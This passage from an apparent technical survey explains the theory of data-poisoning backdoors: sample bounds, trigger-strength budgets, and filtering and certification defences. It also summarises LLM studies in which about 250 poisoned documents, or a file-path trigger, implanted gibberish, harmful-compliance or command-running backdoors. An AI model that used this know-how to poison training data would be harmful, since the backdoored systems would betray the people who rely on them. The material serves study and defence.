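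Both explanations lead to the same classification under the full definition. If 𝒯 includes the input-specific alternatives, all eight repaired networks in the table are still backdoored at a = 60% and c = 0, even though no known trigger has an ASR above 22%. A low ASR for one known τ does not show that every permitted τ fails.

If 𝒯 contains only fixed patterns, the question stays open, because the paper leaves it to future work to search for a single alternative that works across many images.

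## When poisoned training data must produce a backdoor

An attacker who poisons training data acts before the network is trained, so a guarantee about this attack has to concern the learning algorithm. It should state that, given certain clean and poisoned samples, training returns a backdoored classifier with probability at least 1 − δ. Manoj and Blum prove such guarantees for binary classification with labels +1 and −1.

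### What the attacker has to achieve

The learner chooses a classifier from a fixed set H, such as the set of all linear classifiers. Manoj and Blum assume that H contains the true labelling function h\*, so a perfect classifier is available, and that each class makes up at least 2% of inputs. They also assume that the learner returns a classifier with the fewest training errors, a rule known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM).

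The attacker knows D and h\*, and may use any trigger from an agreed set whose members leave the true label unchanged. The attacker chooses a target class t, a trigger τ and a number m, then applies τ to m random inputs from the other class and labels the results t. The attack succeeds if three conditions hold:

1. Every poisoned example has a wrong label, so h\*(τ(x)) ≠ t.
2. Some classifier in H makes no errors on the clean and poisoned training examples together.
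3. Whatever the number of clean training examples, ERM returns a classifier f with Pr[f(τ(x)) = t | y ≠ t] ≥ 1 − ε_adv, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples.

These conditions set no minimum clean accuracy. If the training set had no clean examples, a classifier that always outputs t could satisfy them.

Low clean error follows from the second condition once there are enough clean examples. The argument is shortest when H is finite:

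1. Take a classifier whose true clean error is above ε. The chance that it is right on n independent clean examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn).
2. H contains |H| classifiers, so the chance that any such classifier is right on all n examples is at most |H| exp(−εn).
3. This chance is at most δ once n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.
4. ERM returns a classifier with no training errors, because one exists. Its clean error is therefore at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

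Applying the same four steps to the poisoned examples shows that a classifier on which the trigger often fails is unlikely to fit all m of them. With enough clean and poisoned examples, ERM therefore returns, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, a classifier that is backdoored at a = 1 − ε_adv and c = 1 − ε_clean for any r that permits the trigger.

When H is infinite, its *VC dimension* takes the place of ln|H|. This is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Manoj and Blum require at least a constant times (VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/ε_clean clean examples and a constant times (VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/ε_adv poisoned ones. (The textbook bound for ERM also multiplies the VC term by ln(1/ε), which they leave out.)

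In the second formula, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. For a finite H with a million classifiers, ε_adv = 10% and δ = 1%, the attacker needs 185 poisoned examples. That is 1.8% of the training set if there are 10,000 clean examples and about 0.02% if there are a million.

That depends heavily on the learner fitting every example. In the larger training set, a classifier could get all 185 poisoned examples wrong and still have a training accuracy above 99.9%, so a learner that stops at 99.9% may never learn the backdoor.

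### Why an unused direction is enough

The second condition, that some classifier fits everything, is where an attack can fail. A two-dimensional example shows how an attacker can meet it.

Suppose the clean inputs are (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0), labelled −1. The true label is the sign of x₁. The trigger adds (0, η) for some η > 0, which leaves the true label unchanged. The target class is −1, so a poisoned example is the point (1, η) with the label −1.

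The linear classifier sign(x₁ − (2/η)x₂) fits all of these points. Its scores are 1 for (1, 0), −1 for (−1, 0) and 1 − 2 = −1 for (1, η). It classifies every clean input correctly but misclassifies every triggered positive input.

ERM might return a different linear classifier, but it would have the same backdoor. Any classifier that fits the poisoned example must label (1, η) as −1, and (1, η) is the only triggered source input. A single poisoned example therefore gives an ASR of 100%.

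Manoj and Blum's existence theorem extends this construction to classifiers that take the sign of a weighted sum of features. It assumes that some features are unused, meaning they are zero on all clean inputs. The trigger must make at least one unused feature nonzero, always with the same sign, and must not change the other features. Let R be the true rule's largest absolute score on the training inputs, and let v be the smallest absolute value the trigger gives the unused feature. A weight of size 2R/v on that feature shifts the score of a triggered training input by at least 2R, which is enough to reverse its sign. Clean inputs keep their scores because the feature is zero on them. In the example, R = 1 and v = η, so the weight is 2/η.

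Images of handwritten digits have such unused features because their corner pixels are almost always black. In general, if the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, any nonzero pattern perpendicular to that subspace works as a trigger.

The attacker may not need to know which subspace contains the clean data. If the subspace has dimension s and the input space has a much larger dimension d, a random trigger pattern of length 1 is nearly perpendicular to the subspace. Its projection onto the subspace has length about √(s/d), or 0.1 for s = 100 and d = 10,000. Only this projection can change the true label, and it cannot if it is shorter than the clean data's margin γ.

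Manoj and Blum proved that a random pattern works if d is at least a constant times s ln(s/δ)/γ². Manoj's *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reduced the s ln(s/δ) factor to s + ln(1/δ). For s = 100 and δ = 1%, the requirement falls from 921/γ² to 105/γ², ignoring the constants.

### Why a small trigger needs large weights

In the example, the weight on x₂ must grow in magnitude as the trigger shrinks. To compare weights fairly, suppose every training example must have a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Then (1, 0) requires w₁ ≥ 1 and (1, η) requires w₁ + ηw₂ ≤ −1, so w₂ ≤ −2/η. At η = 0.1, the weight on x₂ must be at most −20, whereas the clean data alone need only w = (1, 0).

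The same reasoning works for any linear classifier. The score has to change by at least 2 between x and τ(x), and it can change by at most ‖w‖ × ‖τ(x) − x‖. So ‖w‖ ≥ 2/‖τ(x) − x‖.

This inequality underlies Manoj and Blum's theorem that a learner that requires a margin of γ cannot fit the contaminated training set if triggers have size at most γ. Requiring that margin means requiring ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, so a working trigger would have to move inputs by at least 2γ.

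The training set must contain enough clean and enough poisoned examples that a classifier fitting them all would also classify most new examples of each kind correctly, with the required scores. It need not contain both x and τ(x) for the same x. For at least one source input x, such a classifier would meet the requirements on both x and τ(x), which the inequality rules out. The sample sizes depend on R²/γ², not on the number of dimensions. Here R now bounds the length of the clean inputs.

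The defence works only if the learner sets the limit on ‖w‖ well. In the example γ = 1, and the limit ‖w‖ ≤ 1 excludes triggers of every size because w₁ alone already reaches it. A limit of 2 allows any trigger with η of about 1.15 or more. A user seldom knows the true margin of the clean data. When the theorem's assumptions don't hold, failure to fit is also weak evidence of an attack, since one accidentally mislabelled example can cause it.

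### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum turn the idea of an unused direction into a general measure. H can *memorize* k sets of inputs on top of h\* if the sets are non-empty and don't overlap, and if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in H does two things:

- It gives each set its assigned label.
- It agrees with h\* on clean inputs with probability 1.

The *memorization capacity* is the largest such k. In the two-dimensional example, the set containing only the point (1, η) qualifies because sign(x₁) labels that point +1, sign(x₁ − (2/η)x₂) labels it −1, and both classify clean inputs perfectly.

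For backdoors, the relevant sets are those that a permitted trigger can produce from the source inputs. If the capacity for these sets is at least 1, there is an attack with the number of poisoned examples given earlier that meets all three conditions. If it is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once with different triggers. If it is zero, no attack can meet the conditions.

Whether a linear classifier is vulnerable to backdoor poisoning depends on the data. When the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space and the attacker may add any pattern, the capacity is at least d − s.

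Suppose instead that the clean inputs fill a disc centred on the origin, that every small region of the disc has positive probability, and that H contains only lines through the origin. Tilting the true boundary even slightly mislabels a wedge of the disc, so the true classifier is the only perfect one and the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum prove this for closed, bounded convex sets in any dimension, excluding points exactly on the true boundary. The VC dimension is the same whether or not the data fill the space, so the capacity depends on how much flexibility H has left after fitting the clean data.

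An attack can succeed even when the data fill the whole space. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with true label −1 up to 0.5 and +1 above it. If H allows three changes of label, it contains a classifier that is correct everywhere except at 0.75, which it labels −1. A trigger that moves every positive input to 0.75 shifts each by at most 0.25 and always succeeds.

Zero capacity rules out only attacks that don't reduce clean accuracy at all, so it is a weaker protection than it sounds. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that one positive input in 1,000 is naturally at (1, η), with the correct label, and that the only permitted trigger adds (0, η). Labelling (1, η) as −1 now misclassifies those clean inputs, so the capacity is zero.

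But 10,000 clean examples, half of them positive, would include only about five at that point. If the attacker adds 100 poisoned examples there, ERM labels the point −1, because that causes about five training errors instead of 100. The resulting classifier has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 99.95%. It fails the second condition for Manoj and Blum's attack but is backdoored under the full definition at a = c = 99%.

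### Filtering poison and learning robustly

The same framework gives results for the defender. The *robust loss* of a classifier is the share of labelled examples that it misclassifies under at least one permitted trigger. Leaving the input unchanged counts as a permitted trigger, so the robust loss includes ordinary errors.

Manoj and Blum's detection procedure finds the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the training set. It accepts this classifier if the loss is at most 2ε and otherwise rejects the data as corrupted. For example, take 990 clean examples from the original two-dimensional problem, half of them positive, and ten poisoned ones, with (0, η) as the only trigger:

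| Classifier | Ordinary training errors | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁) | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| sign(x₁ − (2/η)x₂) | None | 49.5% |

ERM would return the second classifier because it fits all the training data, including the poison. Minimising robust loss returns the first, which does not fit the poison. If the attacker adds much more poison, the lowest achievable robust loss rises above the threshold and the learner rejects the data. In experiments with neural networks on handwritten digits, robust training loss rose with the share of poison, and classifiers with low robust training loss also had low robust test loss.

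Manoj and Blum also ask whether a defender must find the poisoned examples to learn safely. They prove that a solution to either of two tasks, filtering and robust learning, gives a solution to the other. *Filtering* means returning a subset of the training set on which minimising the robust loss gives a classifier with low robust loss on D. *Robust learning* means returning such a classifier by any method.

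The proof of one direction is short. After filtering, the learner minimises the robust loss on the remaining examples. The proof assumes that at most a third of the training set is poisoned and that the filter keeps nearly all the clean examples.

For the other direction, suppose someone already has a robust classifier, which labels triggered source inputs with their true class. The poisoned examples carry the label t, so deleting the examples whose labels differ from the classifier's predictions removes most of the poison and little else. The classifier should not have been trained on the examples it filters, since it may have memorized them. Training on half the data and filtering the other half avoids this, although the training half could contain up to twice the original share of poison. The theorem assumes that at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and that the robust learner tolerates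 twice the actual share.

The equivalence rests on several assumptions:

- The learner knows the exact set of permitted triggers, and none of them changes the true label.
- The VC dimension of the robust loss is finite, so that low robust loss on enough training data carries over to new data.
- For the equivalence to cover computing time as well as the amount of data, the learner must be able to minimise the robust loss efficiently. This is possible for linear classifiers with some sets of added patterns, but can be intractable elsewhere.

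The first assumption lets these results avoid the problem raised in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that a trigger and a natural feature can look identical in the data. If adding antlers is a permitted trigger, the learner has to ignore antlers, even though they are good evidence that an animal is a deer.

### Clean-label poisoning needs more from the trigger

These existence theorems rely on mislabeled poisoned points. In the two-dimensional example, the only triggered points a clean-label attacker could add are negative ones, (−1, η) with label −1. The clean classifier sign(x₁) already fits these points, so ERM need not learn the trigger.

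*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves two bounds for this case that apply to neural networks with any number of classes. Here α is the fraction of the target class that is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training images gives α = 10%.

The first bound limits clean error. With high probability, every network of a given width and depth satisfies

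clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training error + a term that shrinks as 1/√N,

where N is the number of training examples. The proof picks out the unpoisoned examples, which are an ordinary random sample, and applies a standard bound to them. At α = 10% the multiplier is 4.2, so a training error of 1% contributes 4.2% to the bound.

The difficulty is the last term, whose main part is proportional to width × depth × √(number of classes/N). For a network 500 units wide and 18 layers deep, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, this product is 127. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so unless the unstated constant is tiny, the bound gives no information about a network of this size.

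The second bound limits how often the trigger fails, counting inputs of every class. It compares the poisoned network F with a network G trained on clean data, and it needs three conditions on the trigger:

- On triggered images of class t, G gives t a low probability on average. The trigger therefore acts as an adversarial change against an honest network.
- The trigger patterns for images of other classes resemble those for class t. One fixed pattern meets this condition exactly.
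- The difference between F's and G's probabilities for t is about the same on the trigger alone as on an image with the trigger added.

The proof combines them as follows:

1. F fits the poisoned images, so it answers t on triggered images of class t.
2. G does not, so the difference between F and G is large on these images.
3. By the third condition, the difference is also large on the trigger alone.
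4. Triggers for other classes look similar, so the difference is large for them too. Applying the third condition again, F answers t on triggered images of the other classes.

The resulting bound grows with the training loss divided by α and with the amount by which each condition fails. More data reduces the sampling error but not those failures. The third condition is the least satisfying because it concerns the trained network F, so it can't be checked directly before training. Yu and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, it holds for *shortcuts*, their term for triggers that make a related dataset linearly separable.

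They tested the conditions on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. They used two measurements as proxies for the first and third conditions: the honest network's loss, where higher is better for the attacker, and the separation loss, where lower is better. The separation loss is lower when a small network can more easily tell triggered images from clean ones. The ASR includes images already in the target class, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

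| Trigger | Honest network's loss, 16/255 | Separation loss, 16/255 | ASR, 16/255 | ASR, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random noise | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 99% |
| Universal adversarial pattern | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 92% |
| Adversarial change for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 93% |
| Adversarial change and shortcut combined | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 99% |

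When pixel changes are limited to 16/255, only the combined trigger does well on both measurements, and only it has a high attack success rate, which fits the theory. At 32/255 every trigger works fairly well, including the adversarial changes that differ from image to image and so violate the second condition. The conditions are therefore evidently not necessary, though they may be sufficient.

This supports the conditions more than the bound. The experiments measure substitutes for the quantities in the theorem, do not measure the second condition, and do not compare a computed value of the bound with the attack success rate.

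### What the theorems leave out about deep networks

The sample sizes in Manoj and Blum's theorem are far too large to explain attacks on deep networks. ResNet18, the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million weights, and the VC dimension of such networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. At ε_adv = 10%, the theorem would require roughly 100 million poisoned images, ignoring constants, but the combined trigger reached an ASR of 93% with 500.

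With only 500 poisoned images, ERM does not have to produce a backdoor. A network that large can memorize those 500 and ignore the trigger on every other image, which leaves it with no training errors and no backdoor. Another network with no training errors responds to the trigger on every image. ERM can return either network, and the theorem guarantees the second only when there are too many poisoned images to memorize this way.

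Networks are trained by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training loss. The experiments suggest that it often finds the network that responds to the trigger, but neither set of theorems explains why. Manoj and Blum note that their detection result does not automatically extend to deep learning, because arguments based on VC dimension do not explain how well neural networks perform on new data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds leave out the training process.

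Changes to training can also weaken an attack whose trigger was designed around the theory. Six standard defences reduced the combined trigger's ASR from 93% to between 12% and 40%. Some change how the network learns, and one retrains the finished network on clean data, so the final network may not fit the poisoned examples as the second bound requires.

The zero-capacity theorem probably doesn't rule out backdoors in large networks either. These networks can fit training sets with random labels, which suggests they have plenty of capacity left after learning the real task.

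## How much poison and how strong a trigger an attack needs

An attacker who can plant only a few poisoned examples may be able to compensate with a stronger trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik calculate this trade-off for a model small enough to solve exactly. For each poison fraction q, their *budget curve* gives the smallest trigger radius r at which the ASR reaches the level a.

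### A Gaussian mixture and a quadratic neuron

The model has two equally common classes. Inputs of the source class scatter around a point μ and inputs of the target class around −μ, with the same normally distributed noise. The attacker takes a share q of the source class, adds a pattern of ℓ2 length r to each input and relabels it as the target class. The same pattern is the trigger at test time. (Here q is a share of the source class, so the poison makes up q/2 of the whole training set. The exponents below are the same either way.)

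The *signal strength* m is the distance from μ to the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Without poison, clean accuracy is Φ(m), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m, which is 97.7% at m = 2. The trigger's size r also matters only relative to the noise. If the trigger follows one of the noise's principal axes, the relevant quantity is r/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the trigger.

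The classifier is a *quadratic neuron*. It computes

score(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + k⟨u, x⟩² + b

and answers with the source class if the score is positive and the target class if it is negative. Training chooses w, k and b by least squares, aiming for scores of +1 and −1, on an unlimited supply of data. The vector u is the direction of a feature that the neuron squares. In the linear version k is zero, so the neuron has no such feature. In the feature-learning version u points along the trigger, after adjusting for the noise.

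Fixing u in advance is a strong assumption, since a real network would have to find the trigger's direction. Seddik and Seddik tested this assumption by training u as well. The learned u's overlap with the trigger was 64% to 95% of the maximum, but they ran the test only at q = 10%, where the trigger is common.

### Where the two exponents come from

Suppose the trigger is perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes (in noise-adjusted units), so an honest classifier ignores it.

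In the linear model, the poisoned examples are shifted by r along the trigger direction and labeled −1. This creates a correlation between that direction and the label, so least squares gives the direction a negative weight proportional to qr. The trigger also shifts a test input by r, which lowers its score by an amount proportional to qr². The attack stays equally successful if qr² is constant, so the required r is proportional to q^(−1/2).

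The feature-learning model squares the distance along the trigger, which gives about r² for a triggered input. This feature's correlation with the label is proportional to qr², and so is the size of the weight k. The score therefore falls by an amount proportional to qr² × r² = qr⁴, so the r needed for a given drop is proportional to q^(−1/4).

With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger in the feature-learning model. The squaring in the feature-learning model also discards the sign, so subtracting a strong trigger works about as well as adding it, although no poisoned example contains a subtracted trigger.

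The full result for the linear model, when q is small, is

ASR = Φ(−m + ((1 + 2m²)/m) × e/(e + 2)), where e = qr²/σ².

For m = 2 and a = 0.9, the required trigger follows in four steps:

1. Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so −2 + 4.5 × e/(e + 2) must equal 1.28.
2. This gives e/(e + 2) = 3.28/4.5, or about 0.729.
3. Solving for e gives about 5.39.
4. The radius is therefore r = σ√(5.39/q), or about 2.32σ/√q.

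For the feature-learning model, h/(h + 4) replaces e/(e + 2), with h = qr⁴/σ⁴. The same steps give r of about 1.81σ/q^(1/4). This limiting formula is somewhat optimistic for the attacker at larger q, as the model's exact equations show:

| Poison fraction q | Linear model | Feature learning, limiting formula | Feature learning, exact equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23σ | 5.7σ | 7.5σ |
| 0.01% | 232σ | 18.1σ | 18.7σ |

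Both models have the same ceiling on attack success as q approaches zero, Φ((1 + m²)/m), which is 99.4% at m = 2. Least squares only brings the average score of triggered inputs to −1, however strong the trigger is, and noise along the direction that separates the classes pushes a few individual scores back above zero. The ceiling hardly restricts the attacker, because (1 + m²)/m is never below 2, so the ceiling is never below 97.7%.

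*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports a similar plateau in networks trained to imitate recorded actions. With 5% of the frames for one action poisoned, enlarging a square patch beyond about 5×5 pixels did not improve the attack further. The result was the same at 20%. In the quadratic-neuron model, by contrast, more poison would let a smaller trigger reach the plateau.

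Since r is proportional to σ, the smallest effective trigger lies in a direction in which the data vary little. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their discussion, but this contradicts their formula. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also proves, for a related linear model, that low-variance directions are the most effective. It finds that attack success eventually falls as the training trigger grows, but with the test trigger held fixed. This doesn't conflict with the budget curve, along which both triggers grow together.

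### A trigger that needs no poison

A trigger that is not perpendicular to the class signal already affects an honest classifier. Let ρ be the alignment between the two in noise-adjusted units, from −1 (the trigger points from the source class towards the target class) to 1 (it points away). With no poison at all, the model gives

ASR = Φ(−m − ρr/σ).

At m = 2 and ρ = −1, a trigger of size 3.28σ has an attack success rate of 90%. The poison contributed nothing to this, so Seddik and Seddik do not call it a backdoor, and they state their budget curves only for ρ = 0.

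The restriction is necessary because, if the noise is equal in all directions, this trigger is less than half the size of the one that needs 1% poison. An attacker free to choose any pattern would then have no reason to poison the data. The full definition still counts the honest classifier as backdoored if 𝒯 contains the aligned trigger, unless triggers must also preserve the true label.

### Why clean accuracy changes only at second order

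Poison changes the trained weights in proportion to q, but for a fixed trigger it changes clean accuracy only in proportion to q². The unpoisoned classifier is already the best possible for two equally common classes with the same normal noise. Its accuracy is therefore at a maximum, where a small change in the weights changes accuracy only in proportion to the square of that change.

In the proof, the source class loses exactly as much accuracy as the target class gains, to first order in q, so the two changes cancel in the average. At m = 2 and q = 1%, each change is about 0.13 percentage points. The attack therefore leaves no first-order trace in overall accuracy, but Seddik and Seddik's conclusion that it leaves none for a defender is too broad. A clean condition applied to each class separately would detect the change, though measuring it reliably would take tens of thousands of test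 inputs from the source class.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a more general version. If the training loss is smooth and the clean solution is a well-defined minimum, poison generically raises the clean loss in proportion to the square of its share. In their experiments with language models, however, the damage grew as a non-integer power of that share. These experiments used more poison than a typical backdoor attack and planted no specific backdoor, but they give a reason not to assume that the quadratic rule holds for large networks.

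### Experiments with image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the curves on two classes from each of three image sets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They fitted a normal distribution to each pair of classes and trained the quadratic neuron on 10,000 points drawn from it, rather than on the images. They poisoned between 1% and 36% of the source class. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the feature-learning model.

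This confirms the algebra and shows that 10,000 points are enough for it to apply. It is weak evidence about photographs, because the simulated points satisfy the theory's assumption of normal noise by construction. These are the results for q = 1% and r = 3:

| Data fitted to | Clean accuracy, linear | Clean accuracy, feature learning | ASR, linear | ASR, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
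| MNIST | 85% | 97% | 28% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% | 97% | 10% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 72% | 28% | 97% |

The gap in ASR is large, but the two models' clean accuracies also differ by 12 points on MNIST. In the theory, they should be nearly the same when q is small, because only the poison makes k differ from zero. The difference suggests that something other than the trigger feature distinguishes the two models, and it may account for part of the gap in ASR.

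Another experiment compared a neural network trained with its internal features frozen to one trained with features that could adapt. The network with adaptable features needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction on all three image sets. This supports the claim that feature learning makes attacks easier, but it doesn't support the particular exponents.

### A nearly constant number of documents

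Large language models learn from so much text that even 0.1% of it would be an enormous amount for an attacker to write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for an attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, which were all of the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

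This attack has no target class, so success needs another definition. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the results' *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text visibly degraded. Unlike an ASR, which measures how often an attack works, the increase in perplexity measures the average strength of the effect.

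With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop that had little effect on the attack.

Other experiments used a true success rate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when it saw the trigger, and measured the ASR as the share of triggered answers that switched language. The ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and used another language model to judge compliance. Based on a curve fitted to those results, an 80% ASR requires about 30 poisoned examples for a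 dataset of 1,000 and 34 for one of 100,000, though the researchers warn that such fits are sensitive to the choice of data and formula.

The constant depends on the task and the training settings. In the German-language task, a lower learning rate (smaller training steps) raised the number needed from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, in 161 fine-tuning runs that taught a 4-billion-parameter model a hidden action. Every run that reached an ASR of 90% had at least 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 was almost half the data. But the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, which is a much weaker test of whether the number stays constant than a hundredfold change.

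In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a harder behaviour, making a model that operates a computer run the attacker's command. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but only from 2.1% to 10.5% when it was a rare string.

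These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works, so 92.7% could correspond to a success rate as low as 8% per attempt. The study kept the amount of clean text fixed, so it is not a replication of the constant count. It does show that larger models can learn more from the same poison, which may help offset the extra clean data they receive.

It is also unclear how many of these backdoors would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor without any later training. In a separate test of the German-language backdoor, they found that further training on correct behaviour removed most or all of the effect. Hu and colleagues, however, found that the backdoor persisted after a full sequence of clean training stages.

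### How far the theory explains the constant count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for this finding. It explains why an attack on a network that learns features could tolerate a falling poison fraction better than linear analyses suggest, but it does not predict that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples.

If the attacker plants a fixed number of poisoned examples and the clean dataset grows a hundredfold, q falls by a factor of about 100. The feature-learning curve then requires either a trigger about 3.2 times as strong or, with the same trigger, about 100 times as many poisoned examples to restore the original fraction. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the clean data grew a hundredfold and the trigger and model stayed the same.

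A trigger far stronger than necessary could hide the effect of dilution, because success would already be near its maximum. That would not explain why the attack still begins to work at the same number of examples. It is also unclear what r means for a phrase. It might be the size of the phrase's effect on the network's internal features, but these experiments do not measure that.

A more flexible feature might close some of the gap. By the same reasoning, a feature that raised the distance along the trigger to the power p would give r proportional to q^(−1/(2p)), so r would barely change with q when p is large. This is an extrapolation, since Seddik and Seddik leave general networks to future work.

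The theory also cannot give a count of poisoned examples, because it assumes unlimited data and a perfectly minimised loss. Manoj and Blum's sample-size theorems give a number that is independent of the clean data, but only for a learner that fits every training example. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. In their experiments, putting more poisoned examples in each step raised the total number of poisoned examples required, which fits this explanation, but they leave it as a hypothesis.

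## Certifying a finished network

Theorems about poisoned training data do not help someone who downloads a trained network and knows nothing about its training. That person can read the weights, run the network on clean images and perhaps train other networks for comparison. The strongest guarantee they could get would be a proof that the network has no backdoor within stated bounds. A weaker guarantee would come from a detector that always raises an alarm when the network has a particular kind of backdoor.

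### Ruling out every fixed patch

Pham and Sun designed a method for proving that a network has no backdoor triggered by a fixed patch, which overwrites the same pixels of every image with the same values. Given a patch shape, a target class t and a success rate θ, they try to prove that no patch of that shape, whatever its position or colours, makes the network classify a fraction θ or more of images as t.

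A direct proof would be difficult because a patch may fail on some images, and nobody knows in advance which. The method avoids this problem by testing small random groups:

1. Suppose some patch works on at least a share θ of images.
2. Draw K images at random. The patch works on all of them with probability at least θ^K.
3. Call a group *safe* if no patch works on all K of its images. The chance that a random group is safe is then at most 1 − θ^K.
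4. If a clearly larger share of random groups is safe, that is strong evidence that no such patch exists.

With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, θ^K is 0.59, so at most 41% of groups are safe if the network has a patch that works 90% of the time.

K should be neither too small nor too large. With K = 1, few groups are safe even on a good network, because almost every image has some patch that fools the network. With K = 50, about 99.5% of groups could be safe even if a single patch fooled the network on 90% of images, and it would take hundreds of groups to distinguish that network from one with no such patch.

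### Proving that one group is safe

A 3×3 patch fits into a 28×28 image of a handwritten digit in 676 positions, and each of its nine pixels can take any value from 0 to 1. Nobody can try every patch. Pham and Sun instead use *abstract interpretation*, which calculates limits on a network's outputs that hold for all patches at once. For each position, the calculation has four steps:

1. Treat the nine patch pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1, and fix all other pixels at the image's own values.
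2. Work through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, find an upper and a lower limit, written as linear expressions in the neurons of the previous layer.
3. At the last layer, write down the conditions under which t gets the highest score.
4. Do this for all K images, which share the same nine unknowns. If no values satisfy all the conditions together, no patch at this position works on the whole group.

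The shared unknowns in the last step matter because different patches can fool different images even when no single patch fools them all. For example, a patch might fool one image only if its top-left pixel is above 0.7, and another only if that pixel is below 0.4.

A single image is often enough to rule out a position. If the highest possible score for t on that image is below the lowest possible score for some other class, no patch at that position can make the network classify the image as t, so the program can move on to the next position.

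The limits include every output the network can produce and some it cannot. For example, suppose two neurons both always equal a pixel value v between 0 and 1, and the target's lead over the correct class is the first neuron minus the second minus 0.5. The lead is always −0.5, so the attack always fails. Limits that treat the neurons separately would allow the first to be 1 and the second 0, for a lead of 0.5. Limits that write each neuron as a linear expression of v avoid this mistake, but they are still inexact when a neuron's response is curved or has a bend.

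If the program finds that no patch works, that result is therefore a proof. If it finds that a patch might work, which can be a false alarm, it tests the suggested patch on the real network and then searches for a better one. If it finds a patch that works on the whole group, it measures that patch's success rate on the full test set. Otherwise, it cautiously counts the group as not shown to be safe.

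### Why 95 groups are enough

To decide how many groups to examine, Pham and Sun use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which adds one group at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In their worked example, θ = 0.9, K = 5, and the two permitted error rates are both 0.01. The boundary between the two hypotheses is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.4095. A third parameter, also 0.01, sets the values that the test compares on either side of it:

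- If no such patch exists, a share 0.4195 of groups is safe.
- If such a patch exists, a share 0.3995 of groups is safe.

The test tracks the likelihood of the results under the second value divided by their likelihood under the first. Each safe group multiplies this ratio by 0.3995/0.4195, or about 0.952, and each group not shown to be safe multiplies it by 0.6005/0.5805, or about 1.034. The test accepts that no patch exists when the ratio falls to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101.

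After 94 safe groups in a row the ratio is 0.01013, slightly too high to stop the test, which ends after the 95th, when the ratio falls to 0.0096. A network with three hidden layers of ten neurons passed for target 0 after exactly 95 groups, so all of them must have been safe.

Target 2 on the same network took 188 groups. Working backwards from the two multipliers gives 133 safe groups and 55 not shown to be safe. The safe share is still 71%, far above the 41% that a 90% patch would allow.

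Ninety-five groups is a lot for such one-sided evidence. If a 90% patch existed, the chance that six random groups were all safe would be at most 0.4095⁶, or about 0.5%, so a test fixed in advance at six groups would have an error rate below 1%. That test would fail if the program could not prove all six groups safe, whereas the sequential test tolerates some unproven groups. But the sequential test needs so many groups mainly because it is set to distinguish 41.95% from 39.95%, and a wider gap would have required much less computing.

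The 1% error rate also does not quite apply at θ = 0.9. It holds when at most 39.95% of groups are safe, which is guaranteed only if the patch works on at least 90.3% of images. The test has no stated error rate for a patch that works on between 90% and 90.3% of images.

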